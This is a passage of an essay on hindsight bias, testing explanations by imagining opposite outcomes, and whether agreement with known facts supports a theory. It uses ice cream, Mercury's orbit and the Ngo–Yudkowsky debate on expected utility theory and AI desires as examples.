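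In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. This is close to what people do when they imagine the aliens' guess. Guessers who knew an ending credited the uninformed students with 8.7 points more foresight than guessers who didn't know one did. The bias therefore makes people think an ignorant outsider would have predicted well. It counts more against the reader who says aliens could easily have predicted ice cream than against Yudkowsky and Soares, who say the aliens couldn't have.

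People even misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, if the students believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* mistakenly credits Beyth as well as Fischhoff with the Gurkha experiment, which was Fischhoff's alone.

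### How well the results hold up

Fischhoff's groups were small, so replication matters. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. In the largest, which succeeded, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment, where people try to ignore what they know, with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't.

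The other two attempts, Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference. Seda and colleagues registered their plan beforehand and repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. That interval is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint. Even divided among five groups, 431 people would usually have been enough to detect an effect of 0.60, so small samples probably don't explain the whole disagreement.

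A related experiment has a better replication record, though a short one. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) described scientific experiments to people and told some of them the results. According to the summary in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), those who knew a result found it less surprising than those who considered it as a possibility, and thought it more likely to recur. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, also by Chen and colleagues, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40.

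Psychologists have reported hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so it would be surprising if it didn't exist. But its size clearly depends on the task and perhaps on the people, so nobody can correct a claim that ice cream was 60% predictable by subtracting a fixed ten points for hindsight.

Trying hard to ignore the answer doesn't help much. In Fischhoff's experiments it reduced the average effect by 1.6 points out of 10.8, which could easily be chance. Writing the forecast down beforehand works better against false memories, because people can look up what they said, but it is too late for anyone who already knows about ice cream. Slovic and Fischhoff asked participants who knew an experiment's result to explain how the experiment could have come out the opposite way, which people can still do after learning the answer. This reduced the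 bias but did not eliminate it.

### Explaining what didn't happen

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld used the same idea on his readers in 1949. *The American Soldier: An Expository Review* discussed a huge survey of American troops in the Second World War and addressed the complaint that such research only confirms what everybody knows. Lazarsfeld listed some findings, each with a quick explanation. Better educated men had more neurotic symptoms, because intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street. Men from the countryside were in better spirits than men from cities, because they were used to hardship. Southerners coped better with the heat of the Pacific islands, because they were used to hot weather. Men were keener to go home during the fighting than after Germany surrendered, because nobody wants to be killed.

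Lazarsfeld then revealed that every finding on the list was the opposite of what the survey had found. Less educated men, for example, had more symptoms. He added that if he had given the real results first, readers would have called those obvious too. Readers couldn't use their quick explanations to tell the true finding from its reverse. Some of those explanations may still have had some merit, since being used to heat may well help a little.

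Munnich and colleagues describe a related experiment by Wong (1995). Participants read about 12 studies of teaching and saw either the real result or its opposite for each, with or without an explanation. They found results more obvious when an explanation was included.

Making up the explanation yourself can have a similar effect. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The researchers then said they didn't know what had happened to the patient. People who had explained an event still thought it was more likely than people who hadn't, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. In a related study from 1980, which Munnich and colleagues also summarise, participants explained data showing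 either that taking risks makes firefighters better at their jobs or that it makes them worse. They still believed the conclusion they had explained after learning that the data were fake.

So it isn't enough to notice that an explanation feels convincing, because it would probably feel convincing anyway. The *opposite-outcome check* asks instead whether the same reasoning would have explained a different result equally well. You can do it in four steps:

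1. Write down the explanation, separating the facts it uses from the result it explains.
2. Replace the result with one that did not happen but that somebody might sensibly have expected.
3. Explain the false result from the same information set, with about the same effort. You may use permitted facts that the first explanation ignored, but you may not invent any.
4. See what you had to change. If a different choice of facts or a new "because" was enough, the explanation gave little reason to expect the real result. If you had to deny something true, it gave some.

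If an explanation leads you to expect the true result and the false one equally, its likelihood ratio is 1, so learning the true result doesn't change the odds that the explanation is right.

The second explanation should be one short, decent story rather than a long list. Munnich and colleagues report that Sanna and colleagues (2002) asked people to list either two or ten thoughts about how the Gurkha war might have ended differently. Listing two made people think a different ending was more likely, while listing ten made them think it was less likely. Presumably, those asked for ten ran out of good ones and took the difficulty as a sign that a different ending was far-fetched.

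People can also do the exercise and measure very little. Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 paid online workers and 166 psychology students, who read about four studies on subjects such as television and language delay in children. Some learned the results, some also got an explanation, and the rest learned neither. Everyone then had to explain an alternative result. The researchers found little hindsight bias, and they suspect that explaining the alternative straight away had removed it. If they are right, this supports the check. But the people who didn't know the results also had to explain why the actual result might have occurred, and the work of Ross and Lepper suggests that this alone would make it seem more likely to them. Perhaps the groups looked alike because the actual result had come to seem more likely to all of them.

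### Salt, spoons and warm cream

The bear fat thread contains a small, unplanned version of Lazarsfeld's trick. The confident reader said people leave salt out of ice cream because salt would melt it, and thought this might be obvious after all, since the answer had come while typing. Another commenter pointed out that some makers do salt their ice cream, so the reader had easily explained something that isn't true.

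The explanation is based on real physics, since salt does lower the freezing point of water. But sugar lowers it too. By a rough calculation, half a percent of salt by weight, enough to taste, lowers the freezing point of ice cream by about half a degree Celsius, while the usual amount of sugar lowers it by nearly two degrees. If the risk of melting kept salt out, it should have kept sugar out as well. The reader didn't notice this because everyone knows that ice cream is sweet, and nobody was asking why it shouldn't be.

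The person who replied admitted that fancy shops had shaped their view, and most plain vanilla doesn't taste salty. So the reader may have been half right about the fact, but the reasoning would still have been wrong.

Another commenter explained why people prefer their cream frozen solid. The commenter said that for most of their history humans ate solid food and drank only water, so a treat eaten with a spoon feels more like a treat. The commenter also recalled an experiment in which people who ate jelly beans felt full and ate less for the rest of the day, while people who drank the same number of calories ate as much as usual. If milkshakes outsold ice cream, the same experiment would explain that at least as well, because people can keep buying a sweet drink that doesn't fill them up. The claim that humans drank only water is also doubtful, since babies drink milk.

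The check is most useful when somebody builds a full explanation for a food that people do not favour. Here is one for bowls of warm cream with sugar:

Humans begin life drinking warm, sweet, fatty milk, so they associate that combination with safety before they can speak. Their ancestors cooked for hundreds of thousands of years, and heat kills parasites and makes food easier to digest, so people learned to trust warm food. Warmth also releases smells, which help people notice when cream has gone off. Cold numbs the tongue and makes sugar taste weaker, and eating frozen food wastes energy because the body has to heat it. Farms supply the cream and sugar, and warming them takes only a fire, whereas freezing them before modern times took ice, salt and a lot of labour. Aliens who thought about it for five minutes would surely have predicted that humans would eat warm sweetened cream by the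 bowl and not want it frozen.

This uses the reader's own facts about domestication, digestion and parasites, and no step in it is absurd. It even improves on the real explanation by addressing temperature, which the reader admitted was the hard part. It is also fairly close to the truth, since people like custard and hot chocolate. But ice cream is the popular treat, rather than warm cream by the bowl.

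Some parts of the reader's explanation are harder to adapt to a different answer. To explain why supermarkets were full of bear fat, you would have to say that bears are cheap to feed, easy to fence and quick to breed, and none of that is true. The point about domestication therefore passes the check, because it was a reason to expect cattle rather than bears before anyone looked in a shop. The point about digestion does fairly well too, although milk sugar counts against it. The explanations for the cold and for the missing salt fail. The reader was therefore justified in saying that the aliens could have made a better prediction than bear fat, but had much less reason to think they could have predicted ice cream.

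The same check should apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. If humans had mostly kept eating what their ancestors ate, only more of it, defenders of the theory could have said that humans were not yet powerful enough to get what they really wanted, and that the strange foods would come later. The theory doesn't specify how much power is enough. If they would have said this, the invention of ice cream is only weak confirmation. The claim that evolution did not leave humans wanting descendants above all else is harder to defend this way. If people with access to contraception had used it only when it helped them raise more surviving children, Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to give that claim up.

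### Just-so stories

Biologists have argued about this problem for decades. Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) are deliberately fanciful children's tales about things like how the leopard got its spots. In the late 1970s the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould began using the name for plausible but untested evolutionary explanations.

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that many biologists divided an animal into traits, assumed that natural selection had shaped each one for a purpose, and accepted the first purpose that fitted. If that explanation failed, the biologists looked for another purpose and never concluded that the trait had none. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the domes of St Mark's in Venice. They are left over when a dome rests on arches,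 though mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for the pictures.

One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the female had laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive the first time and much less so later. Barash explained that a male has to guard against rivals before the eggs are laid, when another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the same harmless dummy. Barash could have tested between the two explanations by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't.

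Defenders of evolutionary explanations have several replies. Barash said that "just-so story" is merely a rude name for a hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out untested. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams concedes that people can invent an evolutionary explanation for almost anything, but says the same is true of cultural explanations. That is correct, but it only shows that cultural explanations need checking too. David Buss, another psychologist, argues that calling a trait a by-product is also a claim that needs evidence. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to say what the trait is a by-product of.

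A better reply is that good evolutionary explanations predict things nobody has yet looked for. Leda Cosmides, a founder of evolutionary psychology, gives the example of sickness in pregnancy. It could be a side effect of hormones, or it could have evolved to protect the fetus from plant toxins and germs in food during the first three months, when it is most vulnerable. Both would explain the sickness, but they predict aversions to different foods. Lisa DeBruine, also a psychologist, cites a theory that people should overestimate vertical distances, especially when looking down, because falls are dangerous. Researchers tested this and found that people do.

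If people had underestimated heights, someone could have explained that too, by saying that bolder climbers got more fruit. So a sceptic who heard the story about falling only after the result would be right to be unimpressed. But the researchers predicted before they looked that people would overestimate heights, and they could have been wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the date of a prediction matters logically, but it matters in practice because people who commit themselves beforehand can't adjust the story to suit the result.

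This reply works only for explanations that somebody has tested in this way. Gould and Lewontin's complaint still applies to the rest, including nearly all the explanations of ice cream.

The check also depends on the skill of the person doing it. A clever writer can make almost any theory look flexible, while someone less inventive may accept a bad explanation because they didn't think of the rival story. It helps to have someone who doubts the explanation do the check, and then let the explanation's author say which of the substituted steps are false.

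An explanation that fails this check may still be true. The British may have beaten the Gurkhas because their officers learned caution, even though students who believed the Gurkhas had won thought that fact much less relevant. People may like frozen cream because a spoonful of something solid feels more like a treat, as the commenter said. The check shows only that we would have accepted the explanation whether or not it was true, so the fact that we accepted it isn't evidence for it. To test the explanation about cream, someone would have to serve the same sweetened cream frozen to some people and melted to others, and see which group comes back for more.

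## Decide what agreement with known facts is worth

Theories about aliens or future AI usually agree with facts everybody already knows, such as that humans eat ice cream, use contraception and have been to the moon. This agreement must be some evidence for a theory, since disagreement would be evidence against it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how much evidence it is, because probability theory and common sense seem to lead to different answers.

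### Why should the date matter?

Albert Einstein predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight, and astronomers who measured it during the eclipse of 1919 reported that he was right. *Overcoming Bias in the Mother of Science*, a post on the economics blog Econlib, considers what would have happened if he had waited for the measurements and then shown that his theory agreed with them. Far fewer people would have been impressed, but the post argues that, as a matter of pure logic, the evidence would have been just as strong.

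Neither the prior odds on a theory nor the likelihood ratio includes the date when someone thought of the theory. So the fact that people like ice cream supports a theory of human taste equally well whether the theorist thought of it before or after ice cream was invented.

The economist John Maynard Keynes accepted this and in 1921 called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the best guide to the debate, explains his view that prediction seems special because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for proposing it. That reason makes the hypothesis stronger, and a guess made without one is no stronger for having come before the data.

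At the other extreme, the philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a theory can't support it at all, because they could not have refuted it. Colin Howson offered a counterexample. Suppose an urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. You draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 620 of the draws are black. You then propose that about 62% of the tickets are black. You built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, yet they support it very well.

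Howson's example refutes Giere's rule, but the case is unusually favourable because we already have good reason to think that the draws are random and that only one number is unknown. Nobody has a comparably secure framework for explaining desserts, let alone the desires of an AI.

Counting a known fact as evidence also raises a technical difficulty. If you are certain that humans eat ice cream, you give it a probability of 1, and learning it again can't raise the probability of anything. Taken literally, this means that no known fact ever supports a theory. Howson's solution is to calculate with the probabilities you would have had if you hadn't known the fact, but Fischhoff's hindsight experiments suggest that people do this badly. Peter Gerdes, a commenter on the Econlib post, similarly argued that we never write down all our earlier expectations, so we would have to recover an earlier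 state of mind to give an after-the-fact explanation its full weight. Whether an explanation came before or after the fact therefore matters to us, though it wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner who could recover that state of mind.

### The orbit of Mercury

Popper, and later the philosopher Imre Lakatos, counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the fact when the theorist built the theory, a standard called novelty in time. Elie Zahar and John Worrall argued in the 1970s that it matters more whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. A fact the theorist did not use has novelty in use, even if it was already widely known.

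The standard example is Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit. Under Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for most of this shift but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had known about the discrepancy since 1859. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity gave the missing amount, without any adjustable number he could have set to make it fit. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, observes that whatever makes predictions valuable is also present in cases like this, where a theory fits an old fact that played no part in its construction.

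Einstein used Mercury's orbit to help reject an earlier version of his theory, although he didn't tune the final version to fit it. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that the earlier version gave only about 18 arcseconds, and he later listed this among his reasons for abandoning it. Cases like this make some philosophers uneasy about novelty in use, because the strength of the evidence seems to depend on what the theorist was thinking. Worrall later answered by asking whether the theorist *needed* the fact to build the theory. Einstein's equations contain no value that anyone has to set from Mercury's orbit, so the orbit counts fully as evidence for the theory.

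Howson thinks ordinary probability can explain the difference between prediction and after-the-fact explanation without referring to what the theorist was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* describes his comparison of general relativity with a patched version of Newton's theory, in which the sun is flattened by just the right amount to produce Mercury's orbit. Suppose Newton's theory and Einstein's start out equally probable, and that if Newton's is right, there is a 2% chance (an invented figure) that the sun has the required shape. The patched theory then starts out only a fiftieth as probable as Einstein's. Both fit the orbit perfectly, so after the observation Einstein's theory is still fifty times as probable as the patched one.

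A theory fitted to known facts often looks weaker than one that predicted them because its central idea was compatible with many outcomes, and someone chose among them after seeing the answer. The probability of the outcome under the central idea alone already accounts for this, so no further discount is needed. It is a mistake to credit the finished version with having been certain of the result when its details were chosen to fit.

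Worrall makes the same distinction between a central idea and its adjustable parts. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes behind two slits. The bands then support a particular wavelength, but only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. The same distinction applies to Yudkowsky's ice cream example. He now emphasises that people like ice cream cold, and if he uses this fact to decide which odd features humans respond to, the fact supports that detail. It doesn't support his central claim that training leaves a creature with unpredictable desires, because a preference for hot soup would have fitted that claim equally well.

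### What a run of successes tells you about the predictor

Some philosophers still think a successful prediction tells us more than agreement with known facts does. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988), Patrick Maher imagined two people who each list the results of 100 coin tosses. One has watched the first 99 and predicts that the last will be heads. The other writes down all 100 before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Their lists are identical, but almost anybody would trust the second person more about the last toss.

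Maher argues that the second person probably has a reliable method, even if we can't imagine what it is. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is about one in 600 billion billion billion. Even if you had thought the chance of a reliable method was only one in a trillion trillion, the odds in its favour would now be more than 600,000 to 1. The person who watched the tosses could list them from memory, so their list is no evidence that they have such a method.

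Marc Lange objected to Maher's example by changing the sequence. If the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people expect the pattern to continue, there seems to be little reason to trust one more than the other. So he thinks the difference in trust in Maher's case depends on whether the claims in the list seem connected. A random-looking list looks like 100 unrelated claims, and confirming the first 99 gives no reason to believe the last unless something connects them. The predictor's success suggests a hidden connection, but that evidence isn't needed when everyone can already see the pattern.

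Worrall goes further in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, arguing that Maher found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. Most readers will think that Maher's predictor knows something.

But the order matters here only because it rules out copying. If the first 99 tosses had already happened in a locked room, the predictor's list would be just as impressive.

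Roger White (2003) compares a theorist to an archer. An arrow in the bullseye is evidence of good aim, unless the archer walked up and pushed it in by hand. Similarly, if a theory fits data that the theorist didn't design it to fit, that is some evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to find true ones. If the theorist did design it to fit, the fit is no evidence of this, because a poor theorist could have done the same.

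One objection is that a theory designed to fit the known facts can still be true. White can accept this, because he claims only that the fit is then little evidence of the theorist's reliability. A stronger objection is that we could ignore the theorist's record of success and examine the reasoning directly. White replies that even well-informed scientists can't fully see how reliable their own methods are, so the record is still useful evidence. His reply is especially convincing for claims about alien or artificial minds, where people disagree about what good reasoning looks like.

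### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton argues that theorists can bend a theory towards an answer only when they already know it. Chemists once believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This fit the measurements but fit badly with everything else anyone knew about matter.

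Lipton argues that theorists are poor judges of their own repairs. A repair may look natural to the person who made it and contrived to everyone else. Anyone might see that negative weight is a bad idea without asking when somebody thought of it, but if a theory is complicated, outsiders may not notice that a repair is contrived. Knowing that the theorist already knew the fact to be explained is then a reason to examine the theory more closely.

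Hitchcock and Sober (2004) state the worry more precisely in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Real data contain noise, meaning accidental variation that won't repeat. A theory flexible enough to fit all the noise will do badly on new cases, a problem called overfitting.

Suppose an alien records how many portions an ice cream stall sells on five days with different amounts of sunshine. It then fits the results with the best straight line and with a quartic, a curve with enough adjustable numbers to pass through all five points exactly.

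| Hours of sunshine | Portions sold | Straight line | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 20.2 | 21 |
| 3 | 29 | 30.2 | 29 |
| 4 | 41 | 40.2 | 41 |
| 5 | 50 | 50.2 | 50 |
| 6 (a new day) | 61 | 60.2 | 35 |

The flexible curve matches the first five days exactly, while the line is slightly off on each of them. On the sixth day, the line is off by less than one portion and the curve is off by 26. The curve had been fitted to every small accident in the first five days as if it were part of the pattern, so its errors grew as soon as it was used beyond them.

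The alien could have guessed this without waiting for the sixth day. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that you can estimate how well a model will predict by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives the data when fitted as closely as possible, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose sales typically vary randomly by about one portion. If we leave out a constant that is the same for both models, the line scores −1.4 for its fit, and subtracting 2 for its parameters gives −3.4. The quartic scores 0 for its perfect fit, and subtracting 5 gives −5. The line has the higher score, so it is expected to predict better even though it fits the old data less well.

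Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If you can see both theories and calculate their scores, it doesn't matter that only Penny made predictions. If you can't, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and you have no such evidence about Annie. On this view, accommodation is a poor method only when the scientist doesn't guard against overfitting.

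That condition is hard to meet in a verbal argument. In a story about why humans like ice cream, every "unless", every optional fact and every choice of which ancestors to mention is a kind of adjustable parameter, but nobody can count them. The story therefore resembles Annie's theory, except that its workings are hidden.

*What is overfitting* (2021) quotes the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin on a finding that surprised many statisticians, which is that some models fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new cases. A perfect fit therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad. But researchers learned that these models do well by testing them on data the models had not seen, and a theory of alien desires has passed no such test.

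### When it pays to look first

The case for theorising after seeing the data is stronger than these arguments suggest. Max Planck fitted his law of radiation to measurements he already had, and the law helped start quantum physics. *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen, 2025) compares Planck with Dmitri Mendeleev, who predicted undiscovered elements, and models when each approach works better.

Suppose a company has 100 possible recipes for a frozen dessert, and a tasting measures a recipe's quality with some error. One food scientist picks a recipe from theory and then tests it. Another tests all the recipes that theory allows and picks the one with the highest score. The second scientist's score will be too high, because the winner probably had some luck. But the recipe itself will on average be better, because real quality also helped it win. So far, then, the second method is better for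 finding a good dessert, though the first gives a less biased estimate of the chosen recipe's quality.

Chen then supposes that some theories are good and some are bad, and nobody knows which. Making theorists choose before they see the data exposes the bad theories, because theorists can't just pick whatever scores best in the table. He calls this benefit Darwinian Learning. Looking at the data first lets theorists improve their ideas, a benefit he calls Statistical Learning. Looking first is better when Statistical Learning is the larger benefit.

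In Chen's simulations, whether it is better to theorise before or after seeing the data depends on how much good theories differ from bad ones and how noisy the data are. In one simulation, the data are very noisy, and good theories can rule out all but the best two of 100 ideas while bad theories can't rule out any. Theorising after seeing the data then makes the published ideas 30% worse. If good theories can rule out only about the worst 75%, the two methods do equally well, and with any smaller gap between good and bad theories it is better to look at the data first. More data also reduce the disadvantage of looking first. In the noisy case, true quality varies half as much as the measurement error. The two methods do equally well when it varies about 1.4 times as much, which in his model takes roughly eight times as much data.

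Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, concludes that economists should usually look at the data first, because they have enormous datasets and theories of fairly similar quality. He also assumes that a theory allows only some ideas and that everybody knows which ones, but he admits this may not be true in some social sciences.

Arguments about what an AI would want meet none of these conditions. There are few relevant cases, the theories probably differ greatly in quality, and people often can't say what a theory rules out. So Chen's model gives a good reason to demand advance predictions here, although he wrote it to defend explanations after the fact. Even in the cases that favour his defence, the model doesn't make the flattering score any more accurate.

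Dellsén defends accommodation for a different reason. A scientist who makes a public prediction has a motive to fake or massage the results, while one who builds a theory around existing results has no need to. Learning that someone accommodated the data is therefore a small reason to trust the data. This advantage hardly matters for ice cream, because nobody doubts that people eat it.

The motive to fake predictions also shows how much scientists value them. *State of the field*, a 2013 survey of why novel prediction matters, describes a scientist who presents a result she already has as a prediction, then obtains it again. Most people feel that she has claimed more support for her theory than it has. If the order of prediction and result were never informative, it would be hard to say what she gained by lying.

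### "I'm asking for evidence"

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky held a long written dialogue about how dangerous advanced AI would be. Ngo asked which successful predictions supported expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky relies on for much of his case.

Expected utility theory describes how an agent should choose when it doesn't know what will happen. The agent gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose you value ice cream at 10 and bear fat at 6, and the ice cream shop has an even chance of being open. Going to the shop is worth 5, so you should take the bear fat. Yudkowsky expects any AI that can solve many new kinds of problem to work roughly like this internally, weighing outcomes and the paths that lead to them.

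Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence was the Apollo programme. Evolution trained humans to survive on the savanna, and they went to the moon, which suggests that an ability to steer towards goals carries over to situations far from those it was trained in. Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions made with the theory. Yudkowsky said these were rare, because people had already made all the theory's deep predictions using common sense.

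He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. Without evolution, there is no particular reason why creatures should enjoy sex more than, say, rolling down hills. A sceptic might dismiss orgasms as too obvious to count, but they seem obvious only because we have always known about them.

Ngo's best argument was that people have often found a theory that fits the existing data very well and greatly overestimated how much the data favour it. Scientists guard against this by making predictions that could fail, and Yudkowsky didn't seem worried that expected utility theory lacked such predictions. Ngo also thought that a deep theory should explain things in unexpected areas. He agreed that evolutionary psychology explains some obvious facts, but pointed out that many people have misapplied it, and that it is very hard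 to tell who has done so without asking them for advance predictions.

Yudkowsky's best argument was that there is no neutral alternative to reasoning from the examples we have. For general problem-solvers, he said, we have "only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans, and we have already seen what both do. Anyone who refuses to reason from them will still have expectations about AI, but will get them from some other theory that nobody has examined. A person lost in a forest without a map works out as best they can which way is north and walks, with less confidence than a map would give them, rather than waiting for a theory of forests that has passed controlled experiments.

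Ngo replied that he thought people were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so weaknesses in whatever theory implied they were lost were relevant. He also denied recommending helplessness. Because there were only two datapoints, he considered it a bigger omission that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about them.

Yudkowsky is right that known facts can count as evidence, as his example about sex shows. Darwin didn't adjust natural selection to explain orgasms, so they have novelty in use, like Mercury's orbit. The example also passes the opposite-outcome check, because a species that enjoyed only rolling down hills would have been very hard to explain by natural selection. But the example is evidence for evolution, and Ngo had asked about expected utility.

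The human evidence gives weaker support to expected utility theory. Daniel Bernoulli proposed an early version in 1738 to explain why people won't pay enormous sums to play a particular gamble, so theorists were fitting it to human choices from the beginning. The theory starts from the assumption that people want some things more than others, so this can hardly be a novel prediction. Almost every rival theory of the mind also includes such preferences, so the likelihood ratio from observing them is close to 1.

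The more precise version of the theory does make predictions that rivals don't, and humans violate some of them. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. In the first, many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If nothing has a value of zero, the first preference means 11% of the value of one million is more than 10% of the value of five million. The second means it is less, so no set of values is consistent with both preferences.

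Defenders can say that humans follow the theory only roughly and that a more capable mind would follow it more closely. This is reasonable, and Yudkowsky did say "roughly", but it is the kind of patch that Howson says reduces support for a theory, because humans are now only an approximate success for it rather than a clear one. Yudkowsky gave a similar defense earlier in the dialogue, when Ngo mentioned the instinct not to kill, which people don't experience as a means to a further end. He answered that humans don't depart from their goal-directed structure here but understand it poorly. He may be right, but if the theory fits both calculating and uncalculating people, the existence of calculating people supports it less.

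Having only two cases makes this worse, as the ice cream stall example suggests. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit any two points exactly, leaving no data to test it. Yudkowsky would say that his theory is far simpler than that, and that he trusts it because it is simple. The dispute is then about how much freedom he has in applying the theory, which is hard to judge from outside.

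In the comments after the dialogue, Yudkowsky said he thought Ngo was treating an abstract tool like probability theory as if it were an empirical theory like Newton's gravity. He argued that nobody expects calculus to predict a new planet, and that the right question is how we know that a particular thing in the world resembles the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to resemble anything. People can say that money flows and that an economy is turbulent, but that doesn't make fluid dynamics a theory of economics. He wanted advance predictions because they would be hard to produce for someone who had only a suggestive metaphor. This seems the fairest statement of Ngo's request, and Yudkowsky's distinction is correct but doesn't meet it.

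### A prediction about bacteria

Another commenter did try to supply it, with a prediction about how bacteria manage their chemistry. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, which is useful when the supply of each keeps changing. Running both reactions at once would waste energy, so the bacterium should suppress one of them, depending on which substance is plentiful.

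That much is easy to guess, but the commenter's generalisation is more interesting. At any moment, it should be possible to assign a value to every substance in the cell, including the molecules that carry energy, so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose A turns into B without using energy, while turning B back into A uses one unit. If the cell ran both reactions, A could be worth no more than B, and B plus the energy could be worth no more than A, so the energy would have to be worth nothing. If energy is valuable, the cell must suppress one of the reactions. The prediction is that a single set of values will work for hundreds of reactions at once.

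The commenter added a rougher prediction about storage. An organism that stores fat should value it at a weighted average of what the fat would be worth in each environment the organism might soon face. The weights function as probabilities and should be consistent from one stored substance to another.

The commenter had seen no experimental results on either point, so offered both as advance predictions. Ngo called the example very useful and thought collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to bridge the gap between Yudkowsky and his critics.

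If a cell seemed to waste resources, contrary to the predictions, the commenter would expect the waste to have some use nobody had noticed yet, such as letting the cell respond quickly to changes. Another participant complained that this made the theory sound impossible to refute. The commenter replied that the hidden use was a further prediction, and that if biologists investigated and found none, that would count very heavily against the theory.

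Escape routes like this can be legitimate. During the 1919 eclipse, one set of photographs seemed to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers set it aside because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deborah Mayo defends that decision, arguing that the evidence of damage had itself passed a severe test. The philosopher Robert Hudson doubts that the evidence was that strong. The prediction about bacteria needs a similar check. Somebody would have to say beforehand how long biologists should look for a hidden use and what would count as finding one. Otherwise, a defender could always ask for more time.

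Nobody seems to have tested the commenter's exact predictions. Biologists already use a related method, flux balance analysis, which typically assumes that a cell arranges its reactions to grow as fast as possible. It can also calculate how much growth would change if the cell had slightly more of a given substance. So the general idea that bacteria use resources efficiently was not new in 2021, and a fair test would have to focus on whatever the commenter added.

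We would learn less about AI than Ngo wanted to know, even from a complete success. Natural selection removes wasteful bacteria, so a biologist who had never heard of expected utility would also expect most bacteria to avoid waste. The commenter also thought that a system could have consistent values without steering towards a goal. A bacterium might make perfectly consistent trade-offs between fats and sugars without planning anything, but Yudkowsky's fears are about AI systems that plan.

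## Set a test on cases the predictor does not know

The reader who called ice cream predictable never took up the challenge to predict an evolved fact they didn't already know. Biologists have predicted such facts a few times. Their two best-known successes are much better than the explanations of ice cream, though neither is quite as clear a case of prediction as its reputation suggests.

### The moth and the orchid

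In January 1862 Charles Darwin received a box of orchids that included the star orchid of Madagascar, *Angraecum sesquipedale*. Each flower has a hollow spur about a foot long, with nectar at the bottom. "Good Heavens what insect can suck it", he wrote to a friend. *Wallace's Moth and Darwin's Orchid* (Beccaloni, 2017) reprints the passage Darwin published later that year. The spurs he measured were eleven and a half inches long, and only the lowest inch and a half held nectar. An insect would have to reach down ten inches to get to it, so Darwin concluded that Madagascar must have moths with tongues ten to eleven inches long.

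Darwin had more evidence than the length of the spur. *Darwin's Madagascan Hawk Moth Prediction* (Kritsky, 1991) describes how Darwin picked up no pollen when he pushed bristles and needles into the flower, but did with a thicker cylinder. On some tries he also got the pollen onto the part of the flower that receives it. This suggested that only a large moth forcing its tongue in to the base would pollinate the orchid, and that a long spur helped by making the moth strain for the last drop of nectar.

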